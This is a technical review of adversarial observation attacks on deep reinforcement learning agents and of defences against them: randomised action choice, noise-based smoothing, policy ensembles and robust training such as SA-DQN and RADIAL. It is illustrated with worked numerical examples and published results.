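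He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, also perturb every observation. Their attacker uses several stretches of recent history, so that each perturbation builds on earlier ones. It also predicts the advantage of a perturbation, meaning how much more long-run harm it should do than is usual in that state. The method uses this prediction only to choose the perturbation, but an attacker could in principle also use it for timing, by holding back when the expected extra harm is too small to justify intervening.

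In Breakout, a DQN agent that normally scored 356 points averaged 6.6 under this attack when the attacker had full access to its network. It scored 6.4 under TSGE, another recent attack trained on rewards, 34 under FGSM, and 58 under the strategically-timed attack. He and colleagues think timed attacks did worse because critical states are hard to locate. But the comparison did not hold the number of interventions equal, and a timed attack gives up some damage in order to intervene less often. When the attackers had to work from a substitute network, the strategically-timed attack did more damage than FGSM applied at every step, leaving the agent with 68 points instead of 118.

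## Can choosing actions at random protect an agent in principle?

An observation attack defeats a greedy agent as soon as it changes which action ranks first. If the agent draws its action at random, the attacker must shift probability from good actions to bad ones, which usually takes a larger change. Suppose an agent has two actions with Q-values of 0.5 and −0.5, and an altered image moves the network's estimates to −0.01 and 0.01. A greedy agent switches to the bad action, and its expected return drops from 0.5 to −0.5. Under softmax selection with T = 1, the probability of the good action falls from 0.73 to 0.495, so the expected return drops only from 0.23 to just below zero. The attacker would have to move the estimates about twice as far to reverse the two probabilities.

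But the softmax agent loses 0.27 in this state even when nobody attacks. An agent that chooses at random loses little in states where all actions are worth about the same, and a value-gap attacker ignores those states. It attacks where one action is far better than another, which is also where the agent loses most by acting at random.

### The cost of mixing in random actions

Suppose a state has three actions with Q-values of 0.90, 0.20 and −0.80, and an observation attack always makes the network prefer the worst one. A greedy agent gets 0.90 without the attack and −0.80 with it. An agent that chooses uniformly at random ignores the image, so it averages 0.10 in both cases.

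Now let the agent use ε-greedy selection, and let q be the probability that the attacker strikes in this state. The expected return is

(1 − ε)(0.90 − 1.70q) + 0.10ε.

Raising ε helps only if 0.10 is more than 0.90 − 1.70q, which means that q must exceed 0.80/1.70, or about 0.47. This break-even point is the same for every ε:

| Uniform share ε | q = 0 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.47 | q = 0.75 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
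| 0 (greedy) | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.10 | −0.38 | −0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.28 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.10 | −0.14 | −0.35 |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the attacker does not react to the defence, q is fixed and the return is linear in ε. A mixture of greedy and uniformly random action choice therefore never beats the better of the two alone.

In general, the break-even point is the highest Q-value minus the average, divided by the value gap. With two actions it is always one half, and with six it ranges from one sixth, when only one action is bad, to five sixths, when only one is good. Choosing uniformly at random is therefore least suitable when only one move avoids losing the point.

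The probability q differs from the attack rate, because a value-gap attacker who intervenes at 25% of time steps may strike every time this particular state comes up. In a critical state, q is roughly the share of games in which an attacker is present. If a defender expects attacks in only one game out of twenty, the risk of attack does not justify mixing in uniform choice. Mixing does not help against an action override, because the attacker can force the worst action whatever the agent chooses.

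With softmax selection at T = 1, the agent gets 0.51 in this state without an attack, and −0.32 if the attacker can swap the probabilities of the best and worst actions. For q between about 0.45 and 0.49, softmax does better than both greedy and uniform choice, but by 0.02 at most. It offers no guaranteed minimum, because if an altered image gives the worst action a very high estimate, the agent will take that action almost every time. By contrast, no image can affect the share ε of actions chosen uniformly at random.

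### Hiding from a fixed threshold

Mixing also lowers the preference score c(s), the probability of the most preferred action minus that of the least preferred. With a uniform share ε and K actions, each probability becomes (1 − ε)π(a | s) + ε/K. The ε/K terms cancel, so the score shrinks to (1 − ε)c(s). Suppose an A3C agent's score reaches 0.95 in its most critical states and the attacker's threshold β is 0.9. With ε = 0.1, the score in those states falls to 0.855, and the attacker never attacks.

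This protection works only if the attacker reads the final action probabilities and keeps the same threshold. Against DQN agents, Lin and colleagues computed the score from the Q-values, which mixing leaves unchanged. An adaptive attacker who reads the probabilities can multiply β by 1 − ε and strike in the same states as before. The attacker can easily work out ε, because no action's probability falls below ε/K.

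Raising the softmax temperature lowers the score too, but it makes the score follow the value gap more closely. An attacker who lowers the threshold to match would therefore time attacks more accurately.

### Random policies under observation attacks

Analysing a single state leaves out what the agent does next. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied whole decision problems in which an attacker shows the agent another state from an allowed set B(s) in place of each true state s. The attacker knows the agent's policy and minimises its return.

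In an ordinary decision problem without an attacker, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that this is no longer true under observation attacks. Their example has three states in a circle and two actions, "stay" and "move on". The agent earns 1 for moving on from the first state, and 1 for staying in the second or third. All other choices earn nothing. The attacker can make any state look like any other. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

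| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose each action half the time, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A deterministic policy that stays in some states and moves on in others always earns zero, because the attacker can show it whichever state produces the wrong action. The only deterministic policies the attacker can't affect are the two that ignore the observation, always staying and always moving on. Random choice also ignores the observation, and from state 1 it earns more than any deterministic policy.

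From states 2 and 3, however, always staying earns twice as much as random choice. If all three starting states are equally likely, it averages 66.7, compared with 50 for random choice. The theorem shows only that no deterministic policy matches the random one from every state. Random choice can also be improved by making the split uneven. An agent that stays with probability 0.9, whatever it sees, earns 60.7, 65.9 and 63.4 from the three states, while an even split earns 50 from each.

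Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the same example to prove that some problems of this kind have no policy that is best from every starting state, even if random policies are allowed. To earn 100 from state 2 under attack, the agent must stay no matter what it sees, but then it earns nothing from state 1.

These results apply to agents without memory. An agent that could see its true rewards and remember the last one could stay by default and move on whenever staying had earned nothing. From state 1 it would lose one step, then move to state 2 and stay there, earning 99. From states 2 and 3 it would earn 100. This deterministic rule beats every random policy in the table from every starting state.

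Zhang, Chen and colleagues also limited how much an observation attack can cost. Let D be the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state, measured by the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes). The loss of return is then, from every state, at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D,

where R is the largest absolute reward. If the attacker can't change the agent's action probabilities, D is zero and so is the loss.

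The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.005. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used it mainly to justify penalising large values of D during training, including in a method for greedy DQN agents.

A deterministic policy can also have a low bound. Mixing in uniform choice multiplies D by 1 − ε, but D is zero for a deterministic policy that makes the same choice for every allowed image. The bound also covers only the loss relative to the policy's return without an attack, which random choice may already have lowered. In the three-state example, an even split loses nothing to the attacker, but its return without an attack is 50 instead of 100.

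### Overriding the action

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) studied two ways of interfering with an agent's actions. In the first, an adversary takes control with a fixed probability ρ at each step and performs the worst possible action. The researchers proved that the agent always has a deterministic optimal policy in this case.

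The proof rests on a simple split. In each state, the agent's expected return is

(1 − ρ) × (average value of the agent's chosen actions) + ρ × (value of the worst action).

The agent controls only the first part, and choosing at random gives it an average of several actions' values, which can't exceed the value of the best one. These values take future takeovers into account, so the best action may differ from the one the agent would choose without an adversary. For example, an agent near a cliff may protect itself without randomness by taking a longer route on which a single forced step isn't fatal.

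In the second model, actions are continuous and the adversary adds a push to each one. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b, the environment receives (1 − ρ)a + ρb. The best policy in this model may have to be random. In the proof of Tessler and colleagues, both players choose numbers between −1 and 1, and the reward is the square of the combined action. With ρ = 0.2, if the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, which makes the combined action 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the reward 0.36. If the agent picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary does not know which way to push. Its best choice is then not to push, and the expected reward is 0.64.

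The random agent gains only because the adversary commits to a push before seeing the agent's choice. An adversary who saw the choice first would always push the other way and bring the reward back to 0.36. The second model also does not apply directly to Atari games, where no action lies partway between "up" and "down".

The order of moves matters in the same way when an adversary controls how the environment responds. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that deterministic policies are enough if the adversary can set the worst response to each action separately. If the adversary's options for different actions are linked, the problem can become a game in which both sides move at the same time, and the agent may need to randomise. In one example from these notes, the first of two actions leads to a good state with probability p and the second with probability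 1 − p. If the agent always takes the first action, an adversary that controls p sets it to 0, and the agent never reaches the good state. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its action reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is.

### Defence as a game

Tessler and colleagues fix the probability of a takeover in advance. A value-gap attacker instead decides when to attack by looking at the agent's policy, so a defender should consider how the attacker will respond to each possible policy. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent first commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses its best attack against it. The agent wants the policy that does best under that response.

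McMahan and colleagues found that an agent gains nothing by choosing actions at random if the attacker can tamper with states, actions or rewards but not with observations. This is because the attacker sees the agent's chosen action before deciding what to do. In a fully observable problem with a fixed number of steps, the agent can compute its best defence efficiently by working backwards from the last step, considering each action and predicting the attacker's reply.

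Observation attacks are different because the attacker must alter the image before the agent draws its action, so random action choice might deter them. Suppose each intervention carries a penalty of 1.5 for the attacker, in the same units as the return, and the agent again faces Q-values of 0.90, 0.20 and −0.80. Attacking a greedy agent lowers its return by 1.70, so the attack is worthwhile. If the agent instead chooses uniformly at random with probability ε, the attack lowers its expected return by only 1.70(1 − ε). Once ε is above about 0.12, this loss is less than the penalty and the attacker has no reason to attack. With ε just above that threshold, the agent's expected return is about 0.81.

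No deterministic policy does as well as random mixing against this attacker. The greedy agent gets −0.80 whenever it is under attack, and an agent that always takes the second action gets 0.20. Mixing beats greedy choice if an attacker is present in more than about 6% of games. If the attacker strikes regardless of the defence, that threshold is 47%.

The advantage shrinks if the attacker's penalty for intervening is small. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent would need to choose uniformly at random 94% of the time to deter the attack, and would get only about 0.15. The advantage disappears if the attacker can override the action after seeing it. Whenever the agent drew its best action, an override would still make it lose 1.70, more than the attacker's penalty of 1.5. The agent's best defence would then be to take the second action every time, since being forced into the worst action would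 make it lose only 1.00, less than the penalty.

Finding the best defence in a whole game is much harder when the attacker can alter observations. According to McMahan and colleagues, the agent's best policy then generally depends on the whole history, because the agent can't trust what it sees now, as with the memory of past rewards in the three-state example. They also proved that even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, so no efficient general method is known. The best attack on a fixed policy is easier to compute, usually taking time that grows only moderately with the size of the environment and the policy.

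McMahan and colleagues illustrated both attack and defence on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent had 20 steps to cross between opposite corners, earning 1 for each step at the goal and losing 20 for each entry into lava. The attacker could interfere only in two areas near the edges. Without an attack, the agent's best route earned 3. The best observation attack reduced this to −100, and the best action override reduced it to −160. The computed defence followed a route between the two dangerous areas and still earned 3 under attack. The grid favoured the defender because it had a safe route no longer than the original.

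### Maximum-entropy training

An agent can also learn when to be random. Maximum-entropy training adds a bonus for spread-out action probabilities to the reward, so that the agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ [rₜ + T · H(π(· | sₜ))].

H is the entropy of the action probabilities, and T is the weight of the bonus. The best policy under this objective is a softmax over Q-values with temperature T, where the Q-values include future entropy bonuses.

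Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that maximum-entropy training protects an agent against certain changes to its rewards and environment. For changes to the environment, the training objective sets a minimum for the agent's performance under the worst allowed change. The adversary has a limited total amount of change, which it can spread over many states or concentrate in a few. The agent can withstand a total at least as large as its policy's entropy, so a larger T protects it against a wider range of changes.

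The guarantee requires the agent to train on a more pessimistic version of the reward, based on the reward's logarithm and on how unpredictable the environment is. That unpredictability can be hard to estimate. A small T gives little protection. Most importantly, the theorem assumes the agent sees the true state, so it covers changes to the environment and rewards but not observation attacks.

An earlier result has a similar limitation. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proved that for any set of possible reward functions, some training reward makes maximum-entropy training produce the policy that does best in the worst case. But the proof builds that reward from the logarithm of that policy's action probabilities, so anyone using it must already know the policy.

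Eysenbach and Levine describe a protection that comes from learning several ways to do a task. In one test, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded. It used many routes, while an ordinary agent always took the same one.

A maximum-entropy agent differs from an agent with the same amount of noise added everywhere. In a navigation task with penalized areas near the start, the maximum-entropy agent acted almost deterministically until it had passed them, then varied its route. It could often get around a new obstacle on the later part of the route. An ordinary agent with noise added to its actions also got around the obstacle, but it entered the penalized areas.

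The entropy bonus can also lead an agent away from states where it must act precisely. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one, with entropy weighted by T = 1. In the good state, it earns 1 for an action between −0.1 and 0.1 and loses 20 for any other action between −1 and 1. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever it does. Acting precisely in the good state gives an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61, so the state is worth about 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. The bad state allows every action, which gives an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. It is worth about −1 + 0.69 = −0.31, so the maximum-entropy agent prefers it.

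More training does not fix this, because the agent has correctly learned the wrong objective. Zhang, Chang and Gao found a similar problem in a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor aircraft. With realistic flight dynamics, a popular maximum-entropy method always failed to learn to follow a path, while a standard method without the maximum-entropy objective succeeded.

Even when maximum-entropy training works well, it can help a value-gap attacker choose when to attack, because it makes the agent's action probabilities a better guide to how much each choice matters. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues rewarded random behaviour so that the probabilities would reflect this.

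## How well have randomised defences held up in experiments?

No published experiment appears to test softmax or ε-greedy selection directly against a value-gap attack on an agent with a small set of actions. Researchers could easily run this test by taking one trained DQN, letting it choose actions greedily, with ε-greedy selection and with softmax at several temperatures, and attacking each version equally often. To cover an adaptive attacker, they could repeat the attacks with the threshold adjusted to each selection rule. Lin and colleagues compared A3C agents with DQN agents, but these differ in how they learn as well as in how they choose actions.

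Other experiments add randomness to the network's weights, the observation, or the choice among several trained policies. Of these defences, only noisy observations seem to have been tested against an attack timed by the value gap.

### Noise in the network's weights

In a noisy network, or NoisyNet, each weight in the later layers is a learned average plus random noise, whose size is also learned. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value under the current draw of the noise. Noisy networks began as a way to explore during training, in place of ε-greedy selection.

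In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) tested random noise in the network's weights as a defence. For each of three Atari games, they trained two DQN agents with this noise and two ordinary ones that explored with ε-greedy selection, then attacked them with FGSM perturbations of at most 1/255 per pixel. The noisy agents lost less performance in all three games, whether the attacker used the agent's own weights or a substitute network. Behzadan and Munir suggest that perturbations transfer less well from a substitute to a network with random weights.

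An earlier experiment by the same researchers had the opposite result. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) perturbed every observation in Pong and Breakout with almost the same limit, 0.004, and the ε-greedy agents outperformed the noisy ones in every comparison. Many of these agents had already trained under attack, and the ε-greedy ones had taken longer to recover. Behzadan and Munir think the ε-greedy agents therefore saw a wider variety of altered images. If so, the ranking may not hold for agents that trained without attacks.

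Both papers show the returns only as graphs, and the later one used only two agents of each kind per game. Neither paper states whether the noise or the ε-greedy exploration stayed on when the researchers tested the trained agents. If both were off, every agent acted greedily, and the experiments compared what the agents had learned instead of testing random action choice as a defence.

### Noise in the observation

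In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021), the agent adds random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to every number in each new observation, then acts greedily on the result.

The noise makes the choice of action random, even though the agent chooses greedily at the last step. An action's probability is the share of noise draws for which it ranks first. If nearly every noisy version of an image leads to the same action, the agent is almost deterministic, but when two actions are nearly tied, it chooses each about half the time. Unlike mixing in uniformly random actions, smoothing can therefore sacrifice little reward in a critical state, provided the network has learned to recognise the state through the noise.

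The method comes with a guarantee on the total reward. It limits the attacker's perturbations over the whole episode together:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

Suppose that, without an attack, the smoothed agent collects at least a certain total reward with probability p. Under any attack within the budget B, it still does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If p is 0.95, the guaranteed probability is 0.74 when B equals σ and 0.36 when B is twice σ.

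The guarantee holds because the noisy observations with and without an attack overlap. A perturbation of length B moves their centre by B, but the noise spreads them out, so many observations are plausible in both cases. The agent's usual behaviour without an attack must therefore remain fairly common under one. In a game, the attacker can also watch how the agent moves, infer something about the noise, and adjust the next perturbation. Kumar and colleagues proved that even such an attacker can't push the probability below the level calculated by assuming that the whole budget goes into one number of the first observation. That case involves only two overlapping bell curves, and the formula follows from them. They also constructed a one-step game in which the agent does exactly as badly as the formula allows, so no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions.

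To turn this into a guarantee on the average reward, they let the smoothed agent play 10,000 episodes without an attack and estimated how often its reward reached each possible level. They then applied the formula to each level and added up the results. In CartPole, for example, the agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200, so its expected reward is the sum of the probabilities that the pole is still up at each of the 200 steps.

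Earlier guarantees covered only single steps, ensuring that a perturbation of a given size would not change the agent's action. They gave no useful bound on the total reward once a single action might change. The guarantee for policy smoothing holds even if some actions change and the attacker saves the budget for the moments that matter most. It therefore covers every value-gap attack within the budget, and also attackers who plan ahead.

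Kumar and colleagues tested their agents against an attack of this kind. At each step, the attacker considers only actions whose Q-value is at least λ below the highest. If the value gap is smaller than λ, no action qualifies and the attacker does nothing, so λ serves as the threshold β. Otherwise the attacker uses PGD to search for an altered image that would make the agent choose one of these actions, and picks the most harmful action that the remaining budget can produce. The search stops as soon as the agent would switch, which saves budget for later. The researchers tried several values of λ and reported the most damaging.

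The discrete tasks were CartPole, a game of Pong that ended after one point, and 250 steps of Freeway in its hard mode, all with DQN agents. In CartPole and Pong, the smoothed agents were guaranteed a higher average reward under any attack than undefended agents earned under this attack. Kumar and colleagues do not make that claim for Freeway, and they too give the returns only as graphs. The smoothed agents had also trained with noise, so some of the benefit may come from training. Testing an agent that trained with noise but ran without it would have separated the two effects.

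Kumar and colleagues also adapted the attack to the smoothed agents by replacing each Q-value with its average over 128 draws of the noise. The agents withstood this attack far better than guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the guarantee was too pessimistic or the attack too weak. The agent draws its noise only once per step, so the action with the highest average Q-value may not have the highest Q-value in that draw.

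The guarantee failed for a full game of Pong. The formula allows for a game in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, but in Pong each point is nearly independent of the earlier ones. An attacker who wants to spoil 25 points instead of one needs only five times the budget, because the budget grows with the square root of the number of points. To keep the same guarantee, the agent would need five times as much noise in every image, and it could no longer see the ball.

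### Smoothed agents since 2024

Later results for the first smoothed agents have been less favourable. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) compared them with agents that do not use smoothing. The smoothed agents earned notably low rewards without an attack, and under attack the smoothed DQN agents did no better than those without smoothing. Smoothed agents trained with PPO, a method that learns action probabilities directly, did only slightly better under attack than their unsmoothed counterparts. *Breaking the Barrier* also proposes new training methods, S-DQN and S-PPO, and reports that the resulting agents beat both the earlier smoothed agents and robust agents without smoothing, with and without an attack.

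Adding noise to an agent after training can make it perform worse when it isn't under attack. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut the success rate without an attack to about 65% for all the trained policies. The researchers used smoothing to measure how stable the policies were, but recommended running them without it. Less noise may give little protection. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, used σ = 0.01. In a highway-driving task, the agent with noise performed about as well as an undefended one. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the noise only partly reduced the damage.

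Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train agents specifically for smoothing, by widening the action gap. Let q₁ and q₂ be the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state, averaged over the noise and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They show that a perturbation cannot change the best action unless its length exceeds

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.6, the attacker needs a perturbation longer than 0.51σ. If q₂ is 0.85, 0.12σ may be enough.

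The CAMP training method adds a penalty whenever the gap between the two highest Q-values is below a target. Wang and colleagues found that applying the penalty to a network while it was still learning its Q-values made the network overestimate them, so they use two networks. One learns ordinary Q-values from noisy observations, and the other learns to copy the first network's choices while keeping the gap wide.

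In CartPole, with an agent that sees the last five observations, CAMP doubled the guaranteed return at σ = 0.4 compared with ordinary training on noisy observations. The improvements were smaller in the Atari games Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist. Noisy networks gave worse guarantees than ordinary noisy training, which is further evidence against them. CAMP had little effect on average return when the researchers trained and tested agents without noise. CAMP agents averaged 0.91 in one-point Pong, against 0.90 with ordinary training, and both averaged 4.00 in Freeway. In five-observation CartPole, CAMP was slightly worse, at 195.8 against 199.5. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in most tasks.

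Wang and colleagues then attacked the agents, trying to make them choose the action with the lowest Q-value. In the highway-driving task, agents with ordinary noisy training lost much of their return once the total budget reached 0.4, while CAMP agents that had trained with noise were unaffected. However, the attacker used the budget from the first step instead of saving it for the steps where an attack would reduce reward most. Timing could matter a great deal because the budgets are small. The largest in the Atari tests was 0.35, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing all 7,056 pixels of one new frame by 0.001 has a size of 0.084. Changes to several frames combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the budget would cover 17 such frames. A value-gap attacker would save them for the moments when the ball reaches the paddle.

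CAMP widens the gap between the two best actions whether the second best is nearly as good or would lose the game. This may make an attack harder to time, because when the network pushes every gap towards the same target, the attacker can learn less from the gap about how much is at stake. An attacker with an ordinary DQN trained on the same task could get around this by reading the value gap from that network instead.

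### Drawing a policy for each episode

An agent can also keep several complete policies and draw one at the start of each episode. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, train such a set one policy at a time. Each new policy should do much better than all the existing ones against at least one possible attacker.

When the agent is in use, it starts with an equal probability of choosing each policy and adjusts these probabilities after every episode. It divides the episode's reward by the probability of the policy it drew, to make up for policies it rarely tries. It then adds the result to that policy's running score. The probabilities for the next episode are a softmax of these scores. The agent thus learns which policy suits the current attacker.

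The researchers tested the method on four simulated walking tasks with continuous actions. The strongest attack was PA-AD, the one steered by a trained director. The table compares their set of five policies with WocaR-PPO, an earlier defence that trains a single policy:

| Task | WocaR-PPO, no attack | WocaR-PPO, PA-AD | Five policies, no attack | Five policies, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,579 | 3,652 | 2,896 |
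| Walker2d | 4,156 | 2,722 | 6,319 | 5,803 |
| Half-Cheetah | 6,032 | 4,269 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 3,164 | 5,769 | 4,312 |

The set of policies did better in every task, with and without the attack, though in Half-Cheetah its advantage under attack was small compared with the variation between episodes. But WocaR-PPO did better against a weaker trained attacker in Half-Cheetah, scoring 5,365 to the set's 5,089. Liu and colleagues also let the attacker switch between PA-AD and no attack, and the adapting agent again earned more on average than agents with a fixed policy.

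Randomness probably explains little of this advantage. In Walker2d, the advantage was already more than 2,000 points without an attack, so at least one of the five policies must have been better. Once the agent has found the best policy for its opponent, it draws that one most of the time. It needs randomness mainly to keep trying the alternatives.

The adaptation is also slow. In the experiments, the agent needed up to 800 episodes to identify the best policy. The theoretical guarantee is weaker still. With K policies and T episodes, the agent's average shortfall against the best policy in the set is at most

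2H · √(K log K / T),

where H is the highest possible return. For five policies and 800 episodes this is about 20% of H, and it takes 80,000 episodes to bring it down to 2%. A value-gap attacker who needs only a few interventions can ruin the first episode, long before the agent has learned anything about the attack.

### Corrupted rewards during training

*Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) compares ε-greedy with softmax action selection under attack, but the attacker corrupts the rewards while the agent is learning. The agents had to find a goal on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles. They stored their Q-values in a table and learned with SARSA, which updates each Q-value using the action the agent actually takes next. From episode 1,000 onwards, the attacker reversed the sign of the goal reward with a fixed probability.

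At an attack probability of 0.3, all agents got much worse. Those with ε-greedy selection and a low ε partly recovered, while those with softmax selection did not. Above 0.4, every agent failed. The agents that did best gradually reduced ε from 1 to 0, so they chose fewer actions at random over time. At attack probabilities below 0.3, they performed almost as well as without an attack.

The comparison between ε-greedy and softmax selection does not hold the amount of randomness equal. Majadas and colleagues varied ε and the softmax temperature over the same range, mostly from 0.1 to 1, but the same number can produce very different amounts of randomness in the two methods. With their discount of 0.95, when a goal worth 1 is 20 steps away, a step towards it is worth only about 0.035 more than a step away from it. At a temperature of 0.1, softmax takes the right step just 1.4 times as often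 as the opposite one. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, ε-greedy selection takes the best step 92.5% of the time. The softmax agents may have done worse mainly because they behaved far more randomly, and Majadas and colleagues note that the temperature needs careful tuning.

Even a fair comparison would reveal little about attacks on a trained agent. During learning, random choice determines what the agent experiences, which affects how quickly false rewards corrupt its Q-values and whether it can correct them later. A value-gap attack takes place after learning, when the Q-values are fixed, so random choice only changes how likely the agent is to take a harmful action when it sees a false image.

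### Attacks that account for the randomness

An attacker who knows that the agent acts at random can aim at its action probabilities instead of at a single action. Ordinary PGD, as researchers have often applied it to such agents, draws one action for the true observation and one for the altered observation, and tries to push the two apart. Each gradient then depends on which actions happened to come up. DAPGD, an attack by Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, avoids this by comparing the whole distributions. For discrete actions, it maximises

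−ln Σₐ √(π(a | s) · π(a | s̄)),

where s̄ is the altered observation. This quantity, the Bhattacharyya distance, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

The experiments used three tasks in which a simulated car navigates with continuous steering and speed. The table gives the average reward of agents without a defence:

| Task | No attack | Best earlier attack | DAPGD | Extra loss caused by DAPGD |
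|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 6.5% |
| Circle | 42.1 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 4.8% |
| Button | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 44.7% |

The extra loss averages 19%, most of it from one task. It averages 25% for adversarially trained agents, and together these figures give the 22% that Duan and colleagues report overall. These percentages compare drops in reward, so the rewards themselves differ by much less.

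DAPGD does not measure how harmful the new behaviour is. In the earlier example of Pattanaik and colleagues' loss function, image A mostly makes the agent do nothing, while image B makes the worst action the most likely. DAPGD would select image A because it moves the probabilities further from the original distribution (0.115 against 0.088), although image B does nearly twice as much harm to an agent that samples its actions. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) describes an attack without this weakness. The attacker, who must know the agent's random policy, minimises the expected Q-value of the action the agent will draw.

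Attackers can also average over the randomness. If a defence adds noise inside the agent, a gradient from a single draw points partly in a random direction, and an attack that follows it may wander. Averaging many gradients tends to cancel the random parts. With 128 gradients, the random part becomes about 11 times smaller, while the direction that changes the agent's average behaviour remains. In the results of Duan and colleagues, EOTPGD, an earlier attack that adds this averaging to PGD, lowered the reward of undefended agents more than ordinary PGD did in all three tasks. Averaging takes extra computing time, which a live attack may not have.

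Averaging defeats a defence that only makes the gradient noisy, because the altered images that would fool the agent still exist and are just harder to find. Suppose a network favours the better of two actions by 0.2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts this preference at every step, and an altered image can lower it by 0.4. That image reduces the probability of the better action from 0.98 to 0.02. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would protect the agent more, since the probability would fall only from 0.58 to 0.42. But the agent would then choose the worse action 42% of the time even when nobody attacks.

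## How do defences that keep a deterministic choice compare?

An agent that never acts at random can still resist observation attacks. Training can make its network rank the same action first however the attacker alters the image within its limit. Alternatively, the agent can allow for the possibility that its observation is false by taking the action with the best worst-case outcome. Both approaches matter most in states with a large gap in value between the best and worst actions.

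### Keeping the same action on top

Zhang, Chen and colleagues used their bound on the loss under attack to design SA-DQN (state-adversarial DQN). It adds a penalty to the usual DQN training loss:

R = Σₛ max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }.

Here a* is the action the agent prefers at the true image s. The inner maximum runs over every other action a and every image ŝ the attacker could show instead of s. If this maximum is positive, some altered image makes the agent change its action. The penalty stops falling once a* leads every other action by at least the margin c on every allowed image.

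A PGD search for the inner maximum is simple but may miss the worst image. Alternatively, passing the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network, layer by layer, gives an upper bound on that maximum. If the bound is negative, no allowed image can change the action, and the action is certified.

With a pixel limit of 1/255, agents trained with such limits had a certificate for every action they took in 50 test games of Pong and of Freeway. The share of certified actions was 98.4% in Bank Heist and 47.5% in Road Runner. If every action in a game has a certificate, a value-gap attacker who respects the pixel limit can do no damage, however good the timing. But the certificates cover only the states that the researchers checked. When some actions are uncertified, it is also hard to bound an attacker's effect on the whole game, because 20 uncertified states with two possible actions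 each allow about a million different games.

Simply attacking half the frames during training worked badly as a defence. In Pong, the resulting DQN agent scored 10.1 when not attacked and −21, the lowest possible score, when attacked.

SA-DQN requires the same margin in every state, which distorts the Q-values. Suppose three actions have true Q-values of 0.90, 0.89 and −0.80. With c = 1, the network receives a penalty even when the image is unaltered, because the best action leads by only 0.01. To remove the penalty, it has to raise the first Q-value or lower the second until they differ by 1, even though choosing the second action would barely reduce the agent's expected return.

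Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, avoided this by making the margin depend on the difference in Q-values. Their method, RADIAL, minimises

κ · (usual loss) + (1 − κ) · E[ Σ D(y) · max(0, Qhigh(s, y) − Qlow(s, a) + D(y)/2) ],

where the sum runs over all actions y, and a is the action taken. D(y) is Q(s, a) − Q(s, y), or zero if that is negative. Qhigh and Qlow are the highest and lowest Q-values that any allowed image could produce.

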